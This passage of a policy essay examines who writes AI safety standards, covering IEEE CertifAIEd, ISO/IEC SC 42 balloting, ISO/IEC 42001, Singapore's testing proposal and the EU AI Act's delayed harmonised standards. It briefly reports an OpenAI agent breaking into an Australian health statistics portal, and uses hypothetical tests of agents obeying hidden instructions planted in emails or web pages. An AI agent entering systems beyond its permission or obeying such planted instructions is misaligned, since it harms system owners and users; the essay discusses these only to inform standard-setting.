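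Suppose 17 of the 30 members vote for the doctors' clause. That is 57 per cent, well short of the 80 per cent needed. The body would then do better to require hospitals to measure and publish the miss rate for each group, and to send the three options to the ministry with the number of missed patients beside each, than to agree that hospitals must keep misses "acceptably low and fairly distributed", a requirement no hospital could fail. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly. But the standard would lack its most important number, because the body would not have settled the question that most needed several professions.

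### IEEE's ethics standards and certificates

IEEE has made much progress in turning ethical values into things an assessor can check. It says its 7000 series covers transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias and accountability. These standards concern how people work more than how a product performs. The first, IEEE 7000, guides the design process. Another, according to the AI Standards Hub, describes methods developers can use to certify how they worked to remove harmful bias.

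Under IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, assessors judge particular products. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* says the programme's criteria derive from IEEE 7000. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* describes four phases. First, the company and the assessors agree on what the system does and the assessment's scope. They then identify the ethical risks it raises and the criteria that therefore apply. Next, the assessors compare the company's evidence with those criteria. Finally, they award the product a mark if the evidence is good enough.

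Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, as the IEEE Standards Association announced in *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021). The city's utility company, Wiener Stadtwerke, had a system that sorted customers' emails into categories. The IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* describes how the company explained the system, including its data, purpose and effects on staff, to five IEEE experts. The assessment then considered the risks to each of 26 ethical values, such as transparency and dignity.

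The values became technical and organisational criteria, according to slides that the company's data scientist presented at a government forum (Digital Austria, 2022). The technical criteria included reducing false alarms, and the organisational ones included avoiding "Inaction, Delay and Indifference". The company had to supply evidence for each criterion, such as a data analysis, a screenshot, an organisation chart or the minutes of a meeting. For example, if the worry was that customers would be left without an answer, the company could be asked for a document showing who deals with emails that the software cannot classify. The final file, called a Case for Ethics, ran to about 150 pages.

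That is a lot of documentation for software that sorts emails, where a mistake usually means a late reply. It does show that assessors can break a word like "dignity" down into answerable questions. But minutes and organisation charts mainly show that people thought about a value, so for the hospital software, an assessor would also need to know how many urgent patients it missed.

The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists four headings in the CertifAIEd framework: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Safety is not among them. Some of the criteria bear on safety, such as the one on false alarms, but a buyer should not read the mark as a safety certificate. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024), written for a German certification project, includes safety and robustness among its six principles, along with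 sustainability and truthfulness.

It is hard to say how many products have the mark. Besides Vienna's certificate, public announcements identify one for the software company Digicust in 2024, after a process that took roughly a year, according to Euro Security. The IEEE Standards Association's register of certified products may list more. In October 2026 the association announced the first product to pass a related scheme for children's AI, a Greek educational platform that teaches by asking questions. This scheme requires the maker to keep demonstrating compliance as the product changes. The association's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists around 300 assessors, from Brazil to South Korea, so a shortage of assessors is probably not holding the programme back.

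The IEEE Standards Association also offers a cheaper mark, described in *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. For $499 a year, a company gets a listing and can use the words "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" after a basic review by a single licensed assessor. The association says plainly that this does not meet the requirements for certification, but a customer who sees the logo may not know the difference.

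*AI Certification* (2021) criticised the forerunner of CertifAIEd while IEEE was still developing it. It recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, so that each mark would have a definite meaning. It also recommended that assessors examine where a company uses its system. CertifAIEd's second phase partly does this, because the criteria depend on the risks of the particular product.

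### A British consortium and a proposed audit board

In June 2026 the British government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which brings several institutions together for a narrower purpose, that of creating a profession of people who check AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) convened the consortium, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members are the national accreditation service, the national standards organisation BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

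The consortium has five tasks, each with something to deliver in the first year:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners
- requirements on the information that assessors need to see
- recommendations on data standards and on recognition abroad
- recommendations on how assurance could become a formally recognised profession

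These are plans, and the first year runs until about June 2027. The third task may matter most, because an assessor who cannot see the training data or the test results has to take the company's word for them, however ethical and well trained the assessor is.

The consortium knows a lot about measurement, quality and computing. None of its core members is a body of lawyers or doctors, although observers and an industry advisory group also take part. This gap is defensible for a skills framework, but less so for a code of ethics. Some members also have a commercial interest in the result. BSI began selling three new AI assessments in October 2026, including performance tests for applications such as chatbots, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. BSI will therefore help define what makes an assessor competent while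 employing assessors itself.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board, modelled partly on those that set accounting standards, to decide how auditors should examine AI systems and the companies that build them. They want auditors to follow a system from data collection through training to its use by customers, and to examine the company's safety culture, for instance by surveying employees about risks. Auditors would report serious failures even if the company had fixed them before release. They argue that a company that relies on its auditors to find dangerous faults has already failed to build a safe system.

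Manheim and colleagues use copyright to illustrate how the proposal could separate facts from values. An auditor can establish whether a company trained its model on copyrighted books and what it did to exclude them, while legislators decide whether the company may use them. On this view, an audit creates public knowledge but doesn't set requirements. Elsewhere in the article, however, they want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before its developer may continue developing or release it. A board with that power would be judging how much harm is acceptable, which the copyright example leaves to legislators, and it would need a much better claim to represent the public.

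They leave it to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide who would sit on the board, who would pay for it and whether it would accredit auditors. The source of funding alone could determine whether the board is independent.

### Whose values

Agreement among the members of an expert panel does not show that the public agrees. People in the same waiting room may disagree about whether a child should be treated before a pensioner, and countries differ on how much privacy to give up for safety. Even experts do not seem to agree on which values to list, since IEEE's list differs from Corrêa and Mönig's. Rich countries would probably supply most of the members. Johnson and Bowman point out that poorer countries have little role in the intergovernmental groups that discuss AI, and that standards bodies that charge for participation exclude those who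 cannot pay.

Most clauses do not require shared values, which partly answers the objection. In the hospital example, two countries that disagreed about age could still use the same definition of urgency, test and records, while each set its own limit on missed patients. The drug regulators did something similar, with standards that were common but not identical. CONSORT-AI reached its 80 per cent, but it was an easy case because it covered only what researchers should disclose, and few people object to disclosure in principle. Agreeing on how many patients a hospital may miss would be much harder.

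### Delay and vague wording

Liu and colleagues registered their project in May 2019 and published sixteen months later, in September 2020. That is quick for a document with so many contributors, but Manheim and colleagues think that an AI standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Involving more professions also makes a standard longer. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that length may discourage use of STARD-AI, a similar guideline for studies of diagnostic AI, and that the technology may outpace the guideline.

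Manheim and colleagues answer that a permanent board can interpret its standards between revisions, as the American accounting board does when new problems arise. A joint body could go further and let its engineers change a test method within weeks, requiring a full vote only for limits and duties. Language models can now do some of the preparation, though none of these measures would shorten the argument about older patients. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* uses language models to extract and classify recommendations from conflicting cancer guidelines before human experts vote.

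Members of a mixed committee who cannot agree on a number can usually agree on a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable", so they are always tempted to use one. One remedy is a rule that no clause goes to a vote until its drafters have said what test result or missing document would count as a breach. But Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit tends to become a target, because a company that pays to comply has a reason to stop once it meets the limit. A hospital whose rate is capped at 8 per cent gains nothing under the standard by reducing it to 5, unless it must also publish the rate and patients can compare it with those of other hospitals.

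### Decoration and enforcement

Companies may value philosophers and doctors on a committee mainly for the respectability they lend. Manheim and colleagues use the term "safety-washing" for checks that improve a company's reputation without making its product safer, and they expect it wherever companies control the standard or the audit. A joint body could partly protect itself by publishing dissenting opinions and the number of products that failed. Members whose objections were left out could then resign publicly, which would hurt a body that depends on its reputation. Corporate influence on committees is a wider problem that adding philosophers would not solve.

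The joint body would also have no power to make anyone comply. CONSORT-AI provides some evidence of how much this matters, because it was barely enforced. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials of medical AI published after the guideline. The median trial reported 90 per cent of the items on the full checklist, although only 10 trials said they had used CONSORT-AI and only 3 of the 52 journals required or recommended it.

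Most of the items came from the older CONSORT checklist, which researchers had followed for years, so this is less encouraging than it looks. Compliance with some of the new items was poor. Only 20 per cent of trials stated which version of the algorithm they had tested, and without that information nobody can tell whether a hospital is buying the same product. Pressure from journals may have helped. The median trial reported 92 per cent of the items in journals that required the older checklist, compared with 82 per cent in journals that required no guideline. Careful researchers may also prefer strict journals, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

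A researcher can report an algorithm's version in one sentence, whereas a safety standard may delay a company by months, so voluntary compliance would probably be lower. Compulsory licences could help, but it would be quicker for governments to buy only software that meets the standard, and the officials on the joint body could arrange this. A supplier that sold patient-sorting software only to private clinics could still ignore the standard.

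## National standards organisations and the international committees they form

National standards organisations already have the members, money and legal recognition that a joint body of professions would have to find before it could write standards. For decades they have written common standards through ISO and IEC. Their AI committee, SC 42, belongs to JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and IEC set up in 1987 for information technology.

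One argument for having these bodies set AI safety standards too is their record. Cihon credits JTC 1 with some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent have all adopted ISO's data security standards, so American and Chinese companies already follow the same standards on a sensitive subject.

The procedure is also open. Any country's standards organisation may join SC 42, and those that don't join may still vote on the last two drafts of each standard. Under WTO rules, international standards have a special status if their writers follow six principles: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC designed their directives, the rulebook for their committees, to protect these principles (ISO/IEC, 2026). A government that puts a test into a law or a purchasing contract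 should therefore find an ISO/IEC test easier to defend in a trade dispute than one written by its own companies.

### Cihon's argument for existing bodies

In 2019 Cihon worried that governments would compete for AI companies by offering incentives without adding oversight. Each might fear that strict rules would drive companies abroad. An international standard would reduce this risk, because a company would face the same requirement wherever it went. A new treaty organisation, like the one for nuclear energy, might also work, but Cihon thought reformers usually get further with institutions that already exist.

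Cihon's argument relies on how rules spread between countries. When a large market makes a standard compulsory, a multinational may follow it everywhere, because running two systems costs more than running one. The company then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local rivals bear the same cost. DuPont, for example, pressed for a worldwide ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the United States regulated them.

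Cihon also hoped that standards would help rival laboratories trust each other. A laboratory that publicly committed to a safety standard would reveal something about how it worked without publishing its models. Because standards committees generally expect technical arguments, a researcher might influence global rules more by joining one than by testifying to a legislature.

The first step in Cihon's argument, that countries will undercut each other's AI regulations, is the weakest. Cihon admits that countries seldom do this with other regulations, because policies and investments are slow to change, but expects AI to be different because more is at stake. Cihon also found no precedent for a standard that governs basic research. This gap is serious because a dangerous model could cause harm before anyone buys it.

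When Cihon wrote, SC 42 had only a few projects. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into it, and none sat on the British one. Cihon urged researchers to join the group then drafting reports on bias, the robustness of neural networks and trustworthiness in general. SC 42 had published all three by 2021, and about 30 documents by the end of 2024. More than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies attended SC 42's April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), a trade magazine article.

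Cihon was therefore right that the existing committees could produce AI standards. There is less support so far for the hope that they would also make research safer. SC 42's main publications cover vocabulary, data, testing and management. The number of experts at a meeting also does not show how many of them build the most capable models.

### What the national organisations do

The national organisations differ in legal form. BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany are private bodies that their governments recognise. ANSI is also private, but it mostly accredits the many organisations that write American standards. China's SAC is a government agency. Each counts as a national body in ISO and IEC, and can publish an international standard as a national one.

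Most of a national body's work on AI happens in a mirror committee, a domestic group that reads SC 42's drafts and decides the country's comments and vote. Britain's is BSI's ART/1. The US committee, according to Cihon, was open to any US national whom the standards would materially affect. China set up a national group in January 2018 to work with SC 42, and it also coordinated 23 national AI standards projects.

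ISO and IEC expect each national body to take account of all relevant interests in its country, and encourage it to abstain if the country has no agreed view or no experts on the subject. Each national body decides how to form its position, so a country's vote may follow months of debate among companies, consumer groups and officials, or reflect the opinions of only a few people.

National bodies also choose the experts who draft the standard in working groups. These experts act in a personal capacity, so a British expert could argue for a clause that BSI later votes against, though ISO/IEC recommend that experts keep in close contact with the body that appointed them. The committee's chair has no vote and must give up any national position. ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, which prepares the drafts and nominates the chair, but the secretariat must also act in an international, not a national,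 capacity.

Each country has one vote, so Malta's counts as much as China's. Participating members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. Observers receive the documents and may comment. A participating member gets a reminder if it misses a required ballot, or if it skips two meetings in a row and has no experts involved in the committee's work. If it does not respond satisfactorily, it becomes an observer and cannot ask to be a participating member again for 12 months.

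### From proposal to publication

ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date from which ISO, IEC and JTC 1 committees would all follow the same rules. The main stages under these rules are as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Experts explore a subject that may not be ready | Up to 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two thirds of those voting approve, and at least five members offer experts |
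| Preparatory | A working group writes the first draft | No fixed time | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 weeks for each draft, 16 at most | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Both voting tests described below |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two tests |
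| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | Up to 6 weeks | None |

Suppose BSI proposes a standard for testing whether AI agents obey hidden instructions. It has to justify the project, nominate a leader and, if it can, supply a first draft. If the proposal passes, the experts must decide, for example, whether to hide the instructions in emails, web pages or both, and how many trials a laboratory should run.

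Countries have their best chance to change the substance of a draft at the committee stage. The working group must respond to every comment, and the committee may circulate several drafts. The chair and the other committee leaders then judge whether the members have reached consensus. If an important group of members still opposes the text, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed. An opponent can appeal but has no veto, so the leaders have considerable discretion. If they doubt there is consensus, they may put the draft to a vote of participating members, two thirds of whom must approve.

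If the draft passes the enquiry vote without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee can revise it and send it for a final vote. Nobody may change the technical content at that stage, so a country that waits until then can only accept or reject what others have written.

The usual voting and comment periods alone take 38 weeks, or nearly nine months, and drafting and revision take much of the remaining time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, unless it receives the one permitted extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing a test method does not count towards the limit, which would help BSI's project. People disagree about whether this process is too slow for AI.

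Committees can also publish something less than a full standard. If BSI's experts could not agree on everything, they might issue a technical specification, which needs approval from two thirds of the participating members who vote. When the need is urgent, a committee can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. Cihon recommended a similar route, in which AI researchers would write a standard themselves and later transfer it to an international body.

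ISO and IEC own the copyright in their finished standards and sell most of them, so small firms and members of the public may have to pay to read them. From May 2027 each standard will have a stability date, by which the committee must decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

### Counting the votes

A draft passes the enquiry ballot, and later the approval ballot, if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

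Suppose 25 participating members vote on BSI's test. The table shows how a few votes, including those from countries outside the committee, change the result.

| Votes | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 for, 6 against | 76% | 24% | Passes |
| 18 for, 7 against | 72% | 28% | Fails |
| 18 for, 6 against, after one opponent decides to abstain | 75% | 25% | Passes |
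| 18 for, 7 against, plus 3 outside countries for | 72% | 25% | Passes |
| 19 for, 6 against, plus 1 outside country against | 76% | 27% | Fails |
| 16 for, 9 against, plus 20 outside countries for | 64% | 20% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the limit on objections is always the stricter test, so a standard needs 75 per cent approval, as it did in 1994. The two-thirds test matters when outside countries also vote, because it stops them from imposing a standard that too many participating members oppose, as in the last row.

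In a close ballot, supporters can win by persuading one opponent to abstain. An opponent with a political motive has to find a technical fault in the draft. A country that disliked BSI's test because its own companies did badly on it could not give that as its reason, but it could probably object to the number of trials.

SC 42 shares some of its work with other committees. For example, it works with the software engineering committee on how to test AI systems. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) explains that in joint working groups, only the participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds requirement. The choice of lead committee could therefore decide a close ballot.

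### Individuals and companies at IEEE

IEEE has no national delegations. Individuals vote on some projects and member organisations on others. In either case, three quarters of the voting group must return a ballot, and three quarters of those who vote yes or no must approve. If 20 of a company's engineers are interested in a standard, all 20 might vote in an individual ballot, but the company would have one vote in a ballot of organisations. In SC 42, the same engineers could at most help decide how their country votes.

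IEEE's standards work is also much easier to join. When Cihon wrote, anyone could join the work on IEEE's ethics series by writing to the working group, while members of SC 42 working groups had to be appointed by a national body. The exception was the forerunner of the CertifAIEd programme, which admitted only people whose organisations had paid for an advanced membership. The leading AI companies sent very few volunteers to the ethics groups, even though there were almost no barriers to joining.

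In 2019 IEEE's AI standards were further along than SC 42's, but Cihon still advised researchers to concentrate on SC 42. Governments had written ISO standards into their regulations, while Cihon could find no regulation that required an IEEE standard. IEEE had claimed to meet the WTO's principles only in 2017, and nobody had tested the claim. Cihon also believed that government involvement had made earlier standards more effective. These reasons concern enforcement rather than which body writes better standards. IEEE also has a formal liaison with SC 42 and can contribute to its work, which makes the choice between them less stark.

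### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

SC 42's best-known product is its management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation following the standard must decide which of its activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and, separately, their possible effects on individuals and society. An annex lists controls on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving out any control. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. ISO and IEC use a common structure for all their management system standards, so a company already certified for information security can reuse some of that work.

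A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It is useful evidence that somebody in the company is looking for risks and that managers hear about them.

The certificate does not show that the company's products are safe, partly because the company sets its own limits on risk. Suppose its agent obeys hidden instructions in 3 trials out of 200. If the managers follow their own procedure, record their reasons and accept this rate, an auditor who would prefer a stricter limit has little ground for refusing the certificate. The company also chooses which parts of the business the certificate covers. It could include the department that runs its customer-service chatbot and leave out the team that builds the agent, so a buyer needs to read the statement of scope as well as the certificate.

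Some large AI companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Total use is uncertain, and big technology companies are a poor guide to it because they already employ people to handle such audits. The older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, gives an idea of what wide use would look like. According to Cihon, companies in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates under it in 2017, but that was twelve years after its first edition, and ISO/IEC 42001 has been out for less than three.

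### Singapore's standard for testing generative AI

Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that deals more directly with how AI systems behave. It would set common methods for testing generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. IDM reports that it covers benchmarking, in which testers give every system the same tasks, and red-teaming. Singapore's media and technology regulator calls it the first international standard of its kind.

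The aim is to let different organisations and countries repeat and compare each other's results. At present, if one laboratory reports that a chatbot gave dangerous answers in 2 per cent of trials and another reports 6 per cent, the difference may come from the chatbot, the questions or how the testers marked the answers. A common method would remove much of this doubt. It would also be a first attempt to specify good red-teaming, which Sharma thought regulations could not easily do. Somebody else would still have to decide what rate of dangerous answers is acceptable.

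The proposal was before SC 42 at its meeting in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. IDM calls it a proposed standard, which could mean any stage before publication, and notes that review and voting usually take several years. Members may disagree about the content. Testers need tasks fixed enough to give comparable results, but a company that knows the tasks in advance can train its model to pass them. In red-teaming, by contrast, good attackers improvise, so two teams will not get the same result.

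Singapore shows how a small country can have more influence than its single vote would suggest. Its regulator had already built a testing toolkit, AI Verify, and a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications based on language models. Singapore could therefore bring the committee methods already tried in practice, while most other members could only comment on them. The regulator also hosted the April meeting with Enterprise Singapore, another government agency, and the two ran workshops for standards bodies on using ISO/IEC's AI standards.

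### Countries without the experts

Few countries could do what Singapore did. SC 42 has about 40 participating members, of which roughly half are European and five are African (Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo). A participating member has to send people to meetings, study long drafts and vote on all of them. The national bodies pay dues to ISO and IEC, and somebody has to cover the experts' travel and time. ISO/IEC recommend that committees let people attend remotely where possible, which saves air fare, but countries still need to find the experts.

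A new project in SC 42 needs experts from only five participating members. The other countries each have one vote on the result, but by then the experts have already decided what to test and how, so voting does little to correct what they missed. Experts from five rich countries might write a test of hidden instructions that uses only English and misses attacks in Swahili or siSwati.

Governments can lack expertise too. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern the most capable AI systems. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. The assessment used only public information and did not examine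 standards organisations separately, but a country that cannot evaluate AI systems will also struggle to judge a draft standard for evaluating them.

Eswatini, a country of little more than a million people, is trying to build this expertise. allAfrica reports that the country's standards authority and the company AICE Africa opened an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The centre will first introduce AI into the authority's own work, including a system for handling standards, inspections and certificates. It then plans to train auditors, regulators and standards officers, and to offer services to industry.

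The partners also want a laboratory to assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. They intend to use ISO/IEC 42001 and a companion standard on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. Neither contains a test of how well a chatbot works in siSwati, so the laboratory would have to develop its own or adapt an existing one, perhaps Singapore's. The centre may later issue certificates, but only once it has suitable accreditation, qualified staff and validated methods.

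The head of AICE Africa says the aim is to rely less on foreign institutions to evaluate the AI that Africans use. Eswatini is not a participating member of SC 42, and for now the centre prepares it more to apply standards written by other countries than to write standards itself. But if the training succeeds, the authority will have people it could send to a working group.

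## Standards that governments write into law

A country can train experts and send them to help write a good standard, but an AI company can still ignore it. Supporters of regulation therefore argue that standards protect the public only when a government commissions them and punishes companies that fall short. A safety standard matters most for companies that would rather not follow it. Customers and insurers have little reason to press these companies when the people harmed are outsiders, such as job applicants whom their software rejects. A government can fine the companies or ban their products. If it commissions the standard, it can also tell the writers which harms to cover.

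A recent case supports the argument for mandatory standards. Australia's AI safety standard was voluntary when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

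### How the AI Act gives a standard legal effect

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, places extensive duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, Articles 9 to 15 require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, inform users, allow human oversight and make the software accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system. The Act does not specify how accurate the software must be or how to test it.

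The European Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write the detailed standards, and they may refuse. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and experts join it through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems but do not draft. The national organisations then comment and vote on the drafts, much as they do in ISO.

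The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard has legal effect only after this citation. An annex matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers.

A company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the company has broken the law. The company may use its own method instead, but then it must convince the authorities that the method is good enough.

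CEN and CENELEC could have saved work by adopting international standards, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows this only where the international text is compatible with the Act and with the EU's values. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not compatible, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in Article 17. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade union publication, JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of the particular European context. A company that sells its hiring software in Europe and Asia may therefore have to follow two sets of standards, which Cihon hoped international standards would prevent.

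### One standard for ten subjects

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, all by the same deadline: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
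| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| May 2026 | The draft on risk management goes to the national organisations |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The law that postpones the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for uses such as hiring |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
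| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act when European Parliament Research updated its *AI Act* (2025) in October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but some of the published ones, such as technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, do not give a presumption of conformity.

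EN 18286 changes less for the hiring company than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced, "This standard changes everything." The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management system standard, so meeting it cannot show that the software ranks applicants accurately. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which should come closer to testing the product, are still in development.

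JTC 21's secretariat explained the delay in slides for national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). It said that the subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Commission's timetable was also unrealistic. The Commission made its first request 14 months before the EU published the final Act, which left the committee nine months to match its drafts to the law. ISO and IEC normally allow a project up to 36 months. The second deadline fell ten weeks after the second request, but the slides gave it as August 2026, a year later than the request did.

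In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency measure that lets JTC 21 skip the final vote on a draft standard if the national organisations approve it at the enquiry stage (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). JTC 21 can then leave the organisations' comments for the next edition. This saves time, but companies may start using a standard with known faults.

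### How far the late standards explain the postponement

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited the late standards and national governments' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, a second problem that having the standards on time would not have solved.

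The late standards explain why companies wanted more time. In September 2025 JTC 21's secretariat expected the first ones in the second half of 2026, when the duties were due to begin, which would have left companies almost no time to adapt. But nothing in the Act makes its duties depend on a harmonised standard. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late. Lawmakers could have kept the date and accepted a confusing first year, although the missing standards made a delay easier to justify.

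ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission originally proposed applying the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. When the public law took effect would then have partly depended on how fast a private committee worked. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

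The remaining standards may well not be ready by December 2027. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect in the spring of 2027, and any draft that reaches the national organisations after about January 2027 would miss the December date. The Commission's request also expires in February 2027, so the Commission will probably need to extend or replace it.

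The postponement will affect some products for longer than 16 months. Under the amended Act, a system in use before the new date has to meet the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A company that starts selling its hiring software in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years by leaving the software largely unchanged.

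### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and lawmakers did not postpone them. Yet no harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any.

The European Commission directs companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that it has endorsed. According to the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one of the code's commitments requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must also give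 the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

For the company whose agent pays invoices, this could mean that a product manager is responsible for the agent's access to bank accounts, and an internal auditor who does not report to that manager checks the work. Like EN 18286, the commitment concerns how the company is run. The commitment was unclear enough that the Commission published a legal analysis with a detailed checklist.

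A company that follows the code gets no presumption of conformity, so it still has to satisfy the regulator. The Commission calls the code comparable to harmonised standards in practice, which is fair for the guidance it gives, but the penalties come from the Act. The 2026 amendments also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems built on general-purpose models. The office can now inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

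The code suggests that a government can do without a formal standard if the law sets clear duties and a regulator can enforce them. For the high-risk rules, by contrast, the Commission had requested standards on every subject, but companies faced no consequences because their duties had not begun.

### Private committees and fundamental rights

Critics object that a private committee should not settle questions of fundamental rights. The Commission's request tells CEN and CENELEC to help eliminate or minimise risks to these rights, and JTC 21 has to turn that instruction into clauses. For hiring software, a standard might specify which groups of applicants the company must compare and how large a difference between them it must correct. As with COMPAS, drafters who choose a measure of fairness also choose between ideas of equality. The drafters are unelected, yet their choice would help determine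 who has to prove what in a dispute with the authorities.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, took up a complaint about this process. The complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on JTC 21 are. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The committee would still make the choices, but greater openness would help outsiders see how it makes them.

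The Commission sets the task, sends officials to the meetings and can refuse to cite a bad standard, although rejecting one that is already more than a year late would be awkward. Article 41 also lets the Commission write its own specifications if a standard does too little for fundamental rights. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, because the presumption covers only the AI Act.

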